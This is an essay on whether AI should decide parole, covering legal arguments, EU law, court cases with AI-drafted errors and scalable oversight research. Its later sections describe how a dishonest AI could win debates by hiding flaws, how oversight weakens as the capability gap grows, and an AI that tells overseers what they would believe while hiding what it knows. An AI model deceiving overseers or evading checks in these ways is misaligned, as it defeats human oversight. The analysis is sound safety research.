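Susienka asks for more than reasons the prisoner can contest. An AI might state its reasons, consider the prisoner's reply, and change its ruling if the reply was good. If the stated reasons were the ones that drove the ruling, which may be hard to establish, he would have had a real chance to contest it. But he would still not have had a human being who understood what was at stake for him. He might not get that from a tired official with 40 files to finish in a morning, either.

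### Human judges rationalise too

D'Amato remarks that judges are very good at rationalising their results in suitable legal phrases. Volokh similarly says that people often cannot tell why they believed one witness and not another. On his account, the neural networks in their brains produce a reaction, and they then look for an explanation that will persuade others.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges also lack real reasons, that discredits human courts but does not justify AI ones. He also thinks the comparison confuses two levels. In his view, neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, while the AI's statistical processing corresponds to a person's conscious reasoning, where a human judge's reasons operate. He thinks people can suspect a human judge of rationalising but can be certain that an AI is doing so.

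He is right that a failing shared by humans does not excuse the AI, so the point about human judges does not answer his argument. It is still relevant to a board that has to choose between the AI and its own members. If neither decides for the reasons they give, the board cannot use the demand for reasons to choose between them, and it might as well choose whichever is more accurate.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi says juries raise a powerful objection to his view. They decide some of the most serious cases, deliberate in secret and give no reasons, and jurors may vote the same way for different reasons. He suggests that juries only settle facts, for which correlations are good enough, or that each juror at least has a reason of their own. He is not sure that either answer works, and he accepts that the first might allow an AI to sit on a jury.

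### Whether an AI can follow a rule

Language models now write legal arguments and can work through the relevant rules before they state a result, which challenges the third premise. Ebrahimi Afrouzi anticipated this objection and held that generative AI changes nothing, because the text it produces is also only prediction.

But, as Christiano's example of evolution suggests, we cannot tell how a system decides just from how it was trained. A model trained to predict judges' words might have learned to apply the rules that judges apply, because doing so would help it predict what they write. Suppose it states a rule, checks whether the facts satisfy it, and would have ruled the other way had the rule been different. The rule then seems to play the same role in its decision as it does for a human who applies it mechanically, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that such a human meets his standard.

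His point about levels makes this harder for him to resist. If reasons can exist in a person at a higher level than neurons, he has to show that they cannot exist in a machine at a higher level than its statistics. He says that algorithms reduce to what happens in their circuits but human reasoning does not reduce to what happens in the brain, a position that philosophers of mind dispute. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine might fully understand its own rulings, so it is odd to insist that a rule could never be among its reasons for a decision.

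None of this proves that any existing model follows legal rules, because a model could reach a result in some other way and add the reasons afterwards. But the third premise becomes a factual claim about particular systems, which may be true of some and false of others. The premise never applied to programs that work through explicit legal rules, such as D'Amato's computer or Volokh's imaginary Judge Hal.

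### Whether sincerity matters

Volokh accepts that an AI's opinion may not describe how it reached its decision, and asks only that the AI give reasons that support the result. He says people rightly condemn a human judge who rules a certain way to win re-election, because they want judges to act on their real views, but an AI has no real views and so can be neither sincere nor insincere. He thinks people need wise judgments, and that a judge doesn't have to be wise to produce them.

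This answers the argument by rejecting its first premise. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's best response concerns cases with no single right answer. He argues that when several results are defensible, part of what makes one of them right is that it came from a process people can defend in advance. Suppose a board member settles close cases by tossing a coin and then writes an excellent opinion for whichever side wins. A prisoner who lost the toss has good grounds to complain, even though the result is defensible and the opinion is persuasive.

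Volokh can say that his AI does not toss coins, since it picks the result it can defend most persuasively. The arguments do then affect the outcome, but only through how persuasive the AI expects an audience to find them. The judge he condemns also chose the result most likely to persuade people, in that case the voters.

### The price of insisting on a human

D'Amato's main complaint was that Weizenbaum ignored costs. Most people who needed a psychotherapist could not afford one, so for them the alternative to a computer was no therapy. D'Amato compared Weizenbaum's attitude to telling people who have no bread to eat cake. He thought that anyone who wanted to ban the machines had to show that they did considerable harm, and that Weizenbaum had not done so.

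The same is true of parole. At the pace of Louisiana's board before 2024, a board would need 11 years to hear one year's 10,000 applications. It could let the AI approve releases and hear only the applicants the AI would refuse, but if there were 4,000 of those, the hearings would still take more than four years. Victims might also want reasons for the releases.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the choice between backlogs and AI judges a false one. Courts are slow because governments underfund them, and governments could pay for more judges. He thinks the real question is how much people are willing to pay for decisions that rest on reasons.

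The cost counts against his conclusion that people should not use AI judges, but it does not refute his premises, because it does not show that an AI's rulings have the right basis. His conclusion is a recommendation about what to do, and some governments will not hire the extra judges it requires. Where they don't, a prisoner may wait years in prison for a human decision without anyone giving him a reason.

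## The view that a human must answer for the decision

Where the law has addressed these questions, it mostly lets an AI advise but requires a person to decide. The AI may summarise the file, forecast the risk and draft the ruling. The person must adopt the ruling as their own and answer for it, which could mean explaining it to whoever it affects, defending it on appeal, or facing discipline or a lawsuit.

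Supporters usually appeal to moral values such as accountability and autonomy. Lange's argument against complete deference to AI is instead based only on getting decisions right. He thinks even someone less reliable than the AI can sometimes tell that its answer deserves less weight than usual.

### When to overrule a better forecaster

Lange calls his alternative, in which the AI's answer is one reason among others, the *total evidence view*. He turns it into a rule with a default. Once a person has good evidence that an AI is more reliable than they are on some subject, they should defer to it unless at least one of these is true:

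- the case lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the AI
- evidence suggests that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistake
- a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees
- the person has evidence of their own that the AI plausibly did not consider

If the AI recommends refusing the 61-year-old man, a board member deciding whether to accept that would need to know whether anyone has tested the AI on prisoners like him. If the test set contained only 30 men over 60 who had served more than 20 years, and the AI was right about 27 of them, its true accuracy for such men could easily be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. She would also need to know whether the AI was tested on the question it is answering. An AI validated on forecasts of violence, which instruction A requires, has no validated record of judging what the interests of justice demand under instruction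 B.

Bias seldom shows up in a single file. The member could learn of it only if somebody had compared the AI's forecasts with what many prisoners went on to do. That comparison might show, for instance, that the AI overestimates the danger from people convicted of notorious crimes. If the man's robbery had made headlines, she would then have reason to doubt the refusal.

Her own disagreement is not enough, however strong. In the earlier example, the AI was right far more often than the board, so the board is not a comparably reliable authority. It should follow the AI whenever they disagree, unless one of the other conditions applies. This makes the rule closer to the complete deference Lange rejects than its name suggests. A second AI with a similar record would count as a comparable authority, but two AIs that learned from the same old files may agree because they learned the same mistake.

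The member may also have heard that the sister's husband took a job abroad after the AI read the file. Lange suggests that she either give the AI the new fact and ask again, or weigh the fact against the AI's conclusion herself. Asking again would usually be safer, since the AI may have information suggesting that the husband will be home within months. But it can be hard to tell whether a fact is new to the AI. If the AI has more information than the board, it may already have inferred something that the member thinks only she knows, and she would then overrule it for a reason it had taken into account.

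None of these checks requires her to redo the forecast, so even a much weaker overseer can be useful. Lange adds that looking for exceptions keeps people practised in the skills they would need if the AI failed. But the checks would miss an AI that refuses applicants to avoid blame, unless an audit had noticed the pattern or a comparable authority disagreed.

He also concedes that few current systems deserve the default. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks, and a way for users to see when an exception applies. A board whose AI lacks these has good reason to distrust it, apart from any dislike of machines.

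### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Prison release mostly falls under a 2016 directive on policing and criminal penalties, whose Article 11 contains a similar rule.

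The work would be manageable if people reviewed a decision only when the applicant asked. If the AI refused 4,000 applicants and one in ten objected, the board would have only 400 cases to review. However, the applicants who object will not always be the ones the AI was wrong about.

An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The SCHUFA ruling also prevents an organisation from avoiding the article by describing the AI's scores as advice while almost always following them. The CJEU did not say how often a reviewer must disagree. A quota would make little sense, since a reviewer could meet it by overruling good forecasts.

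The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help courts apply the law to facts and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept machine output they should question. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

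These provisions let someone reject a bad output, but they do not require overseers to catch a given share of mistakes. A board member could have full authority to reject the forecast about the 61-year-old man and still have no way to tell whether it was wrong.

Article 86 lets a person seriously harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The board would therefore have to tell the man more than that his score was too high. It would clearly have to explain what part the forecast played in the refusal. It is less clear whether the board would also have to explain how the AI arrived at the forecast, which it might be unable to do.

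The EU had planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as courts and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### Judges who used AI

Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* describes a survey of 112 US federal judges by researchers at Northwestern University. About 60% said they used AI in their judicial work, but fewer than 5% said they used it to inform or make decisions. These figures are self-reported and depend on where each judge draws the line between research and deciding. Palmirani (2026), in *L'IA nella giustizia*, argues that AI in the courts influences the conditions under which judges decide,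 as well as providing technical support.

Article 15 of a 2025 Italian statute, quoted in Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive*, reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. In an early dispute over AI in a judgment, lawyers for a company that had lost a civil case in Oristano, Sardinia, found that the judgment included a chatbot's reply. The reply began "Perfect" and offered to write the paragraph of reasons "in the style of a judgment".

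The company argued that the judge had misused AI, but the Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge in July 2026, Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza, Anf* reports. The court accepted that the judge had plainly used generative AI for drafting, but held that this did not prove the judge had delegated the interpretation, evaluation or decision. The company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court, according to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI*.

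The chatbot had also promised a paragraph consistent with the approach the judge wanted to take, which suggests the judge had already chosen one. La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* quotes a legal website's distinction between asking an AI to present a conclusion more clearly and asking it who is right. The distinction is sound, but one stray line cannot show what else the judge asked. The losing side sees the judgment but not the conversation, so it has little chance to prove that the judge delegated the decision unless judges must keep records of their exchanges with the AI.

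An Italian lawyers' association complained of a double standard, because courts have penalised lawyers for careless use of AI. The comparison is inexact, since some of those lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist, while the complaint about Oristano concerned a sentence that the judge forgot to delete.

US federal judge Henry Wingate made the more serious kind of mistake in an order of 20 July 2025 that temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations from people who did not exist. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify it two days later, and he replaced it the day after that. Reason's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) noted within days that the replacement still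 cited a case nobody could find. Wingate then issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the replacement order.

In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a draft, and that his chambers had published the draft before anyone reviewed it. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He had earlier described the mistakes as clerical, meaning they did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

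The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals. At the hearing in August 2026, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). In October the panel threw out the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and sent the case to a different judge. National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026) reproduces the panel's reasons. Wingate had deleted the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, so the panel thought he might struggle to set aside his earlier views. It also found that returning the case to him would lower public respect for the courts, and that the benefit of a new judge outweighed the burden of starting again.

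The ruling does not forbid judges to use AI. The panel also thought that Wingate had got the law wrong, so it is unclear whether the invented material alone would have been enough to remove him. One of the panel's three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026).

Still, a parole board could adopt the panel's demand. If the AI had invented a prison fight and the board had relied on it to refuse the 61-year-old man, the board would have to explain why the remaining facts justified the refusal before confirming it. Deleting the fight would not be enough. The Cagliari court asked less of the judge in Oristano, but nobody had shown the court any false facts that might have affected the result.

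The third case concerned whether a judge could be sued for handing a whole decision to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, who represented himself, claimed that Mari Parlade, a Nevada judge in his family-law case, had delegated "100%" of her decision-making to AI. He argued that her ruling was therefore not a judicial act, so she had lost the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits over such acts. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) lists the factors the federal court considered: whether issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before her, and whether it arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. None of these factors depends on how a judge reaches a ruling, and the court dismissed the claim in August 2026.

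*Phillips v. Parlade* shows that a judge can be formally responsible for a ruling without being liable to the person it harms. Phillips could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains. The case does not establish that Parlade used AI, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports that allegation. The court also did not decide whether a judge may delegate a ruling. US courts generally give parole board members similar protection from liability when they decide whether to release someone.

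### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that handles disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases. Both sides must agree to use it and to rely on documents alone. The AI summarises each side's claims and lets the parties check the summary. It then weighs the evidence, recommends an outcome and drafts a reasoned award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

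This resembles Volokh's suggestion that businesses could try AI as an arbitrator before courts used it as a judge. The AAA said it had trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, but that figure does not measure how often the drafts are right. Outsiders would find it hard to compile a track record, because arbitration awards are usually confidential. A useful test would be to have human arbitrators decide a sample of disputes before seeing the AI's drafts, and then publish how often the two results differed and which result independent experts preferred.

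The human reviewer's work is especially important here because US courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident partiality or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is generally not enough, so if the reviewer misses one, the losing company will probably still be bound by the award. The company did at least agree to the procedure, whereas a prisoner has no say in how the parole board decides.

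### Signing without checking

In February 2026 a tax court in Palermo issued a judgment that still contained a chatbot's note saying it had removed repetitions and tidied the text. The newspaper Domani concluded that nobody could have reread the judgment, and asked how far it was still the human decision that Italian law requires. A requirement that a person decide is easy to meet formally, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer studied the case.

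A parole board would be under more pressure to sign without checking. Five minutes on each of 10,000 files would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. Five minutes might be enough to read a summary and a recommendation, both of which the AI may have written. How well people spot a machine's mistakes is a separate question. More time would not solve every problem. Francesco Petrelli, who heads Italy's association of criminal lawyers, objects in Libero Quotidiano's *Giudice scagionato, "chi gli ha scritto la sentenza"* that a judge is supposed to control the criteria for a decision but cannot check the results of an opaque algorithm.

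Making someone answer for decisions can even discourage them from checking the AI's recommendations. If a parole board member overrules a refusal the AI recommended and the prisoner then hurts someone, reporters will want to know why she ignored the AI. If she accepts a mistaken refusal, probably nobody will find out, so her safest course is to accept every refusal the AI recommends.

Defenders of human responsibility can reply that holding a person responsible does some good even when the review fails. After the errors in his order became public, Wingate required a second law clerk to review every draft independently and had his staff print out each case cited in a draft. The appeal court could examine his explanation, find it inadequate and reassign the case. In Italy, judges may also face discipline. *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza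 artificiale* (2026) lists possible offences, including improperly entrusting a judge's work to others and giving only the appearance of reasons. When an official is responsible, the prisoner can also petition someone with the power to reopen the case.

Most of these benefits depend on someone discovering the error. The state's lawyers quickly noticed that the Mississippi order named the wrong parties. If an AI wrongly predicts that a prisoner will commit a crime, the prisoner has no such obvious mistake to point to.

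The reply also does not show that a person has to sign every decision. A legislature could make the head of the parole board answer for the AI as a whole, and require them to publish its error rates, reopen cases when an audit finds a bias, and compensate people it wrongly kept in prison. That would preserve much of the value of responsibility without implying that someone had weighed each file. Susienka wants a human to appreciate what a decision means for the particular person, and neither this arrangement nor a signature after five minutes would meet that requirement.

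## The view that each decision must be checkable by someone weaker than the AI

A board member who has to answer for a decision still needs a way to tell whether it is wrong, and many alignment researchers think the AI should help provide one. An AI that is right about 98% of applicants would still decide 200 of 10,000 applications wrongly, and the board member can't be sure from that average whether the man of 61 is among the 200. On this view, the AI should have to convince a weaker verifier that its decision about him is right, through a procedure that would probably expose a wrong decision.

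Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let a weaker verifier judge the work of a stronger AI. Several of these methods borrow from a branch of computer science that is about 40 years old.

### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a verifier with far less computing power questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the idea to a 1985 paper and gives the two properties such a system needs. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. *Soundness* means that any prover, even a dishonest one, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

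A standard illustration has a colour-blind verifier and two balls that look identical to him. The prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. A prover who was guessing would answer 20 rounds correctly only about once in a million attempts (2^20), so after 20 correct answers the verifier can be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

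This calculation assumes the rounds are independent and the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much work on checking AI output, including its authors' own earlier guarantees, assumes a faultless verifier. Suppose one verifier in 100 stands in front of a mirror, so that the prover can watch every swap. The chance of accepting a false claim stays at about 1%, whether there are 20 rounds or 2,000. A parole board member who misunderstands what a risk forecast means will probably misunderstand it in every round.

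### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies interactive proofs to AI. A self-proving model answers a question and then has to pass a check by a verifier, a simple program that a person has written and shown to be sound. Soundness means that, for every question, the verifier will almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the model does. The model's success rate is still an average over many questions, but someone whose answer has passed the check no longer has to rely on that average.

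Researchers had a small model find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and give a proof that a verifier could check. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and the proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, which is 6. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 6, and the same reasoning for other pairs means a wrong answer can never pass both checks.

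Without proofs, the model was right 99.8% of the time. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof in 60.3% of cases. Rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples worked best, with a correct answer and a valid proof in 96.0% of cases and a correct answer in 98.6%.

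A parole AI with those last figures would give the board 9,600 proved decisions and 400 unproved ones. Of the 400, 140 would be wrong and 260 would be right. The board would not know which were wrong, but it would know that all the mistakes were among those 400.

Nobody knows how to write such a verifier for parole, because the program needs an exact test of correctness. Under instruction A, correctness depends on whether a man will commit a violent offence after his release, and no calculation on his file can settle that. Under instruction B, somebody would have to define precisely what the interests of justice require. A case with several acceptable outcomes is not the obstacle, since Amit and colleagues extend their definitions to questions with more than one correct answer. The board could still demand proofs for parts of a decision. For example, a program can check that the AI added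 up the time served correctly and that a sentence it quotes appears in the file.

Such a proof also need not describe how the AI reached its answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving one model to solve the problem and training another to produce a checkable proof of the same answer. That would satisfy someone who wants to know whether the answer is right, but not Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who cares about the actual basis for the decision.

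### Two AIs and a human judge

Since nobody can write the verifier for parole, a person may have to judge the decisions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AIs debate in front of that person. Both AIs first answer the same question, and their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements, and the person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

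A debate can reduce a large dispute to one small enough for a weaker judge to check. For example, two AIs might disagree about how many prime numbers there are below a million. If one AI gives a false total, it must also give a false count for at least one half of the range. Its opponent picks out that half, and the first AI has to split it in two again. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that number, and has only had to add and subtract to get there.

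A judge with limited computing time who checks a single AI's solution can handle the problems that computer scientists call NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If the same judge listens to two perfect debaters, the judge can handle the problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length and that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real AIs will not debate perfectly and human judges are not algorithms.

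A parole debate might start from the forecast that the 61-year-old man would break his brother-in-law's nose. The AI arguing for release says the two men wouldn't be living together, because the brother-in-law has rented a flat in another city. The AI arguing for refusal replies that the lease lasts only three months, so he will be home before the predicted quarrel. The AI arguing for release says the lease lasts two years. The board member then checks the date in the lease.

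She is relying on each AI to have picked its best argument, because she has not repeated the forecast or looked at the thousands of other facts that might bear on it. If there were someone else the man was likely to attack, the AI arguing for refusal should have named that person at the start, and under the rules it loses if it changes its argument halfway. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can see who won the game, and one game between strong players is good evidence of which is better.

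Debates under instruction B may never come down to something as easy to check as a lease, because the last point in dispute may be whether 22 years in prison is enough for killing a shopkeeper. Irving and colleagues admit that someone could trust debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They also worry that judges may believe whatever they want to hear.

Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a way to train an AI, and they say the AI can answer without a debate once it is trained. But a board that wants to check the decision on each applicant would have to keep holding debates. At half an hour for each of 10,000 applications, that would take 5,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of two or three people.

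### Flaws that nobody can find

A dishonest AI can win a debate even when both AIs know that its argument is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this *obfuscated arguments problem* using a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. The dishonest AI claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest AI knows that at least one of these statements is false but not which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose.

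In a parole case, an AI might defend a refusal with 5,000 small inferences from prison records, telephone logs and the histories of similar men. An opposing AI's own forecast might show that the man is harmless, so the argument for refusal must contain a mistake. But the opposing AI might not be able to find that mistake in the time the board allows.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing the opponent's job. The *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* gives the probability that each one is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate was.

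Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 25% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way among four more subclaims, the next estimate is off by only about 6 points. A prover that cannot find the flaw in its own argument therefore gains very little by hiding it.

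They prove that an estimator can do this on average against any dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. However, the computing power it needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each step. Their bound includes a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover can win only if its argument is also *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. The paper gives the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the conclusion is at most four times as likely to be wrong as each study. In an argument with 12 steps that all have to be correct, the conclusion can be 12 times as likely to be wrong as each step. If the only available arguments are too fragile,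 the method rejects them even when they are correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but in a parole case people will disagree about which side is safe. Rejecting the AI's argument releases the man if the AI has to prove that he is dangerous, but keeps him in prison if it has to prove that he is harmless. The board would have to decide who bears the burden of proof without help from the mathematics.

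The guarantee also holds only on average. Under it, an AI trained successfully in this way will correctly answer nearly all questions of the kind it was trained on, which is less than this view requires for each applicant. An earlier version of the main theorem also had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

### Spot checks on a single AI

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and would rather question one AI. Classical interactive proofs cannot check a calculation that relies on human judgment, because they need every step in exact mathematical form. They show that a verifier can still check such a calculation efficiently if the calculation is *robust*, meaning that a small share of wrong judgments would not change the result.

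Suppose an AI's recommendation rests on 2,000 small judgments about a file, such as whether a particular incident was a threat, and would stand even if 5% of them were wrong. If more than 5% are wrong, a board member who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding a mistake. In some protocols of this kind, the AI must also send a kind of digital fingerprint of its questions and answers at the start, which makes them harder to change after the verifier reveals which ones it will check.

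Spot checks are much less useful if the whole case depends on one judgment, since a random sample of 60 judgments would probably miss it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind can work efficiently for every calculation. They suggest making calculations more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote would help only if the people's mistakes were unrelated.

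### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each announced a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge identified 48.2% of the digits from random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit, the honest player won 74.4% of the debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

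These comparisons are not quite equal, because the judge chose among ten digits when it worked alone but only two in the main debates. On the other hand, the liar counted as winning if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. Neither player could lie about what a pixel looked like, an advantage a board seldom has with evidence from witnesses.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debates in ordinary language. Two AI models debated questions about a story that they could read but the judge could not. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When the judges were weaker AI models, the figures were 76% and 48%.

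Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after listening to one AI that had been randomly assigned to defend a right or a wrong answer. They were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when there was no such text. The mixed results are probably the better guide for a parole board, which can read the same file as its AI and has trouble mainly because it can infer less from it.

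*Confirmation bias* (2025), a later study with human judges, was less encouraging. People evaluated answers from a system that they knew was usually but not always right. The simple forms of assistance it tested brought no overall advantage. In one experiment, arguments for both answers did help people when the system was wrong. In another, people who looked things up online became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

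*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) examines how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. It treats oversight as a game and rates each side on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about one point in 11 games. It covers four games, including debate, the deception game Mafia, and a game about hidden flaws in computer code. It also considers *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next.

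For a gap of 400 points, nested oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, and about 10% in each of the other two games. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These figures come from games between AI models, so we can't use them to predict how often a parole board would fail. But they suggest that a method that works for a slightly stronger AI may not work for a much stronger one.

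Companies do not seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### The diamond in the vault

An AI might also know something that the verifier never learns. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs the security system of a vault containing a diamond. People watch through a camera and approve of what the AI does if they can still see the diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the people watching will still approve. But the AI can predict in great detail what happens inside the vault, so somewhere in its workings it represents the theft.

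They could train the AI to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, and reward the answers they believe are correct. But two very different systems would do equally well in this training. One reports what the AI knows about the diamond. The other works out what a person looking at the camera image would believe, and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and if such a case gets into the training, people will reward the wrong system.

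The 61-year-old man has a clean disciplinary record. Suppose this is only because the guards on his wing never wrote up fights, and the AI has inferred this from the dates of visits to the prison doctor. If the board asks whether he has been violent in prison, a system that reports what the board would believe will answer no. Human approval during training cannot rule out such a system, because the board would have approved of that answer.

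Debate might help here, since an opposing AI could point to the doctor's records. It would help less if the AI's knowledge came from thousands of faint patterns that no short argument could convey. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider a series of training methods that might favour the system that reports what it knows. For each, they describe a situation in which training could still favour the other system, and they leave the problem open. Their standard is very demanding, though, because they reject a method if they can think of any plausible way for it to fail. A board might reasonably use a method that failed only in far-fetched cases, if it could tell how far-fetched they were.

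### An AI that can say it does not know

An AI that always answers cannot avoid some errors, even with unlimited computing power. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves this for certain problems in basic arithmetic. In the paper's example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments and wants to finish as quickly as possible. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should have only the faster one, for two seconds.

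Comparing the two rates is easy when they are written as fractions. But a rate can also be described by a computer program that prints its digits one at a time. If two such programs have each printed 0.5000 so far, the rates may be equal, so that any way of dividing the dose is right, or they may differ at the thousandth digit, so that only one treatment is right. This is roughly why an AI that has to answer at some point can get it wrong.

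*Consistent reasoning*, as Bastounis and colleagues use the term, means answering correctly however someone words the problem. For collections of problems like this one, they prove the following:

1. If each problem comes in only one fixed wording, there is an AI that always answers correctly.
2. An AI that accepts every equivalent wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.
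3. Detecting these wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the original problems, and no checker that uses randomness can do better than a coin toss on every input.
4. There are problems that an AI can answer correctly although no AI can give a logically correct explanation of the answer.
5. There is an AI that accepts every wording, works for a set time, and then either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or says "I don't know". With enough time, it will answer every problem in the collection that has a single solution.

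The second result assumes that the AI always answers, accepts any wording, and puts no limit on the length of a question. Bastounis and colleagues argue that any AI with human-level intelligence must meet the last condition, because a person with a scrollbar could find the final digit of a string of any length. That is a claim about what should count as intelligence, and a parole board can limit the length of a file. Bastounis and colleagues know how to construct questions that the AI will get wrong, but these questions are peculiar and may be slightly longer than the AI's own program. They say that an AI will also fail on shorter questions, but the theorem gives no error rate for ordinary questions and does not cover predictions about people.

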